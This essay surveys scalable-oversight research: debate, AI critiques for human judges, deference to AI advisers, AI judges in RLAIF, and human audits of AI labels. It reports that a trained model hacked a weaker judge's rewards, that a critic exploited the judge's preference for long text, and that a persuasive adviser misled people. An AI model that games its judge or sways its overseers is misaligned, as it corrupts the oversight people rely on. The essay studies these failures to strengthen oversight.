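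*Right Answer, Wrong Method* gives an example from science problems. A solver can find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, without doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. Each step is correct, so checking the steps won't reveal the shortcut. When the researchers used a step checker to look for such shortcuts, only about 42 per cent of the solutions it flagged contained one.

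### Why an argument can be easier to check than an answer

"AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The person may be able to judge correctly without being able to solve the problem, because each system has a reason to point out the other's errors.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge might need to read. Suppose one system, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. Another, Bob, either accepts her answer or points to one step that he says doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and an honest Bob can point to it. If all her steps are right, any step Bob picks will pass.

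The number of bits that the judge has to read is at most:

log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a million steps, this is about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob chose and 3 give Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. Doubling the number of steps adds only one bit.

This argument assumes that Bob can find the error and that the judge can check any step reliably. Suppose the judge consistently misjudges one kind of step, which makes up a thousandth of the calculation. A random check would rarely land on such a step, but a dishonest Bob could point to one every time. Many real questions also have no agreed list of steps. The judge may have to decide whether a source is trustworthy or a risk is acceptable, and persuasive writing can influence both decisions.

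### What critiques and debates do for human judges

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each layer of criticism makes judging easier. They asked 32 graduates to work on 64 school mathematics questions. People who answered a question directly were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for those who first saw two other people's answers and 91 per cent for those who also saw two critiques.

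Part of this gain comes from combining several people's work. A majority vote among five independent answers, which takes about as much effort as the critiques, was right 82 per cent of the time. The critiques therefore added about 9 percentage points over a majority vote in mathematics, but less than 2 points, or one question out of 64, on a set of visual puzzles.

Two other studies tested debates on people who started with strong or mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that the researchers had assigned to the wrong side half the time. The AI systems had access to relevant sources.

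In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of their participants began with a false belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that had no special access to sources.

| Study | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
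|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues, harder mathematics | Two AI answers | 43.8% | 68.8% |
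| Wen, Lou and colleagues, harder mathematics | Two AI answers and two AI critiques | 43.8% | 70.3% |

Debate beat a single adviser in both studies that compared them. But the 57.6 per cent result seems to come from only 92 judges. That gives it a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The gain looks large because the participants started below 50 per cent. Voting helped, but when judges discussed a debate together, their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 per cent.

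Adding more layers of AI criticism did not keep helping either. In the harder mathematics task, where the larger of two AI models wrote the answers and critiques, people's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 65.6 per cent when they also saw critiques of the critiques. This difference of about three questions could be chance, but accuracy also fell slightly with the same addition when the smaller model was used.

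### When the label becomes the assistant's

A persuasive assistant can lead a judge away from the right answer. In the COVID-19 study, when people started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 per cent of their final answers were right. When people started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, they switched 75 per cent of the time.

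Deferring usually works better in practice, because a real assistant is right more than half the time. The resulting gain in accuracy makes the problem harder to notice. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions before and after talking to an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, still below the AI's own. Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall.

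If labellers copy the same assistant, they will agree with one another. In a small test for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show an effect, and the critique may have helped them judge more accurately. But a developer who saw only the higher agreement couldn't tell whether the labellers had judged better or had just been influenced by the same critique.

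Jain and colleagues found that the risk depends on what the assistant displays. They tested nine displays against no assistance, using sentences about which their AI fact-checker was unsure. Showing people search results with quotations from web pages raised their accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. This helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain.

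By the later round, people had practised enough that the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help is useful as labellers improve.

Accuracy in the study was highest when the AI fact-checker and people divided the work. The AI alone was right about 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences. When Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, along with the quotations, and took a majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences.

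The reported figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 168 remaining errors were in sentences the AI was confident about. Nobody checks those sentences in this arrangement, so even perfect human judges could raise overall accuracy only to about 93 per cent. To do better, people would have to check some of the AI's confident verdicts too.

### Replacing the human labels

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. It doesn't get tired or bored, it can read more than a person has time for, and a developer can cheaply average many of its verdicts. But the system in training can still learn to exploit the judge's consistent errors.

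Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

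The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this also prevents the critic from explaining complicated errors in full. People have a similar bias towards long text, so a debate with human judges might need the same limit.

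Using several AI judges may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confident but disagreed with the dataset's label. The median verdict of three language models matched that judge's verdict in 82 of them. Some of those labels may be wrong, as some of the physicists' solutions were, so someone still has to work out whether the judges or the label is mistaken in each case.

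Oversight may become harder as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that tested four kinds of oversight as games between AI systems. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but all four worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

Written principles reduce a different human limit, the inconsistency of thousands of separate judgements. People write the rules once and an AI system applies them to every case. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model legal cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and the model followed precedent more accurately than the judges had. Whether this makes it a better judge depends on whether a judge should ever depart from precedent to reach a fairer result. The people who write the principles have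 to answer such questions, and they may disagree, overlook cases or have no settled view.

Automatic checks avoid human judgement when a question has a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues rewrote their physics problems to ask for numbers so that a program could grade them. But they later found that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer. Checking the final number also can't detect a solution that avoids the intended method.

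People therefore still have to audit AI labels, and the same limits affect how well they do it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review them. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29 per cent of those off by two.

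Suppose an AI judge gets 50 of every 1,000 labels wrong and auditors perform as these experts did. The auditors will flag 22 of the wrong labels and miss the other 28. They will also flag 95 correct labels, so about four in five flags will be false alarms. A developer can plant known errors to estimate how many real ones the auditors miss, but only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the AI judge's own.
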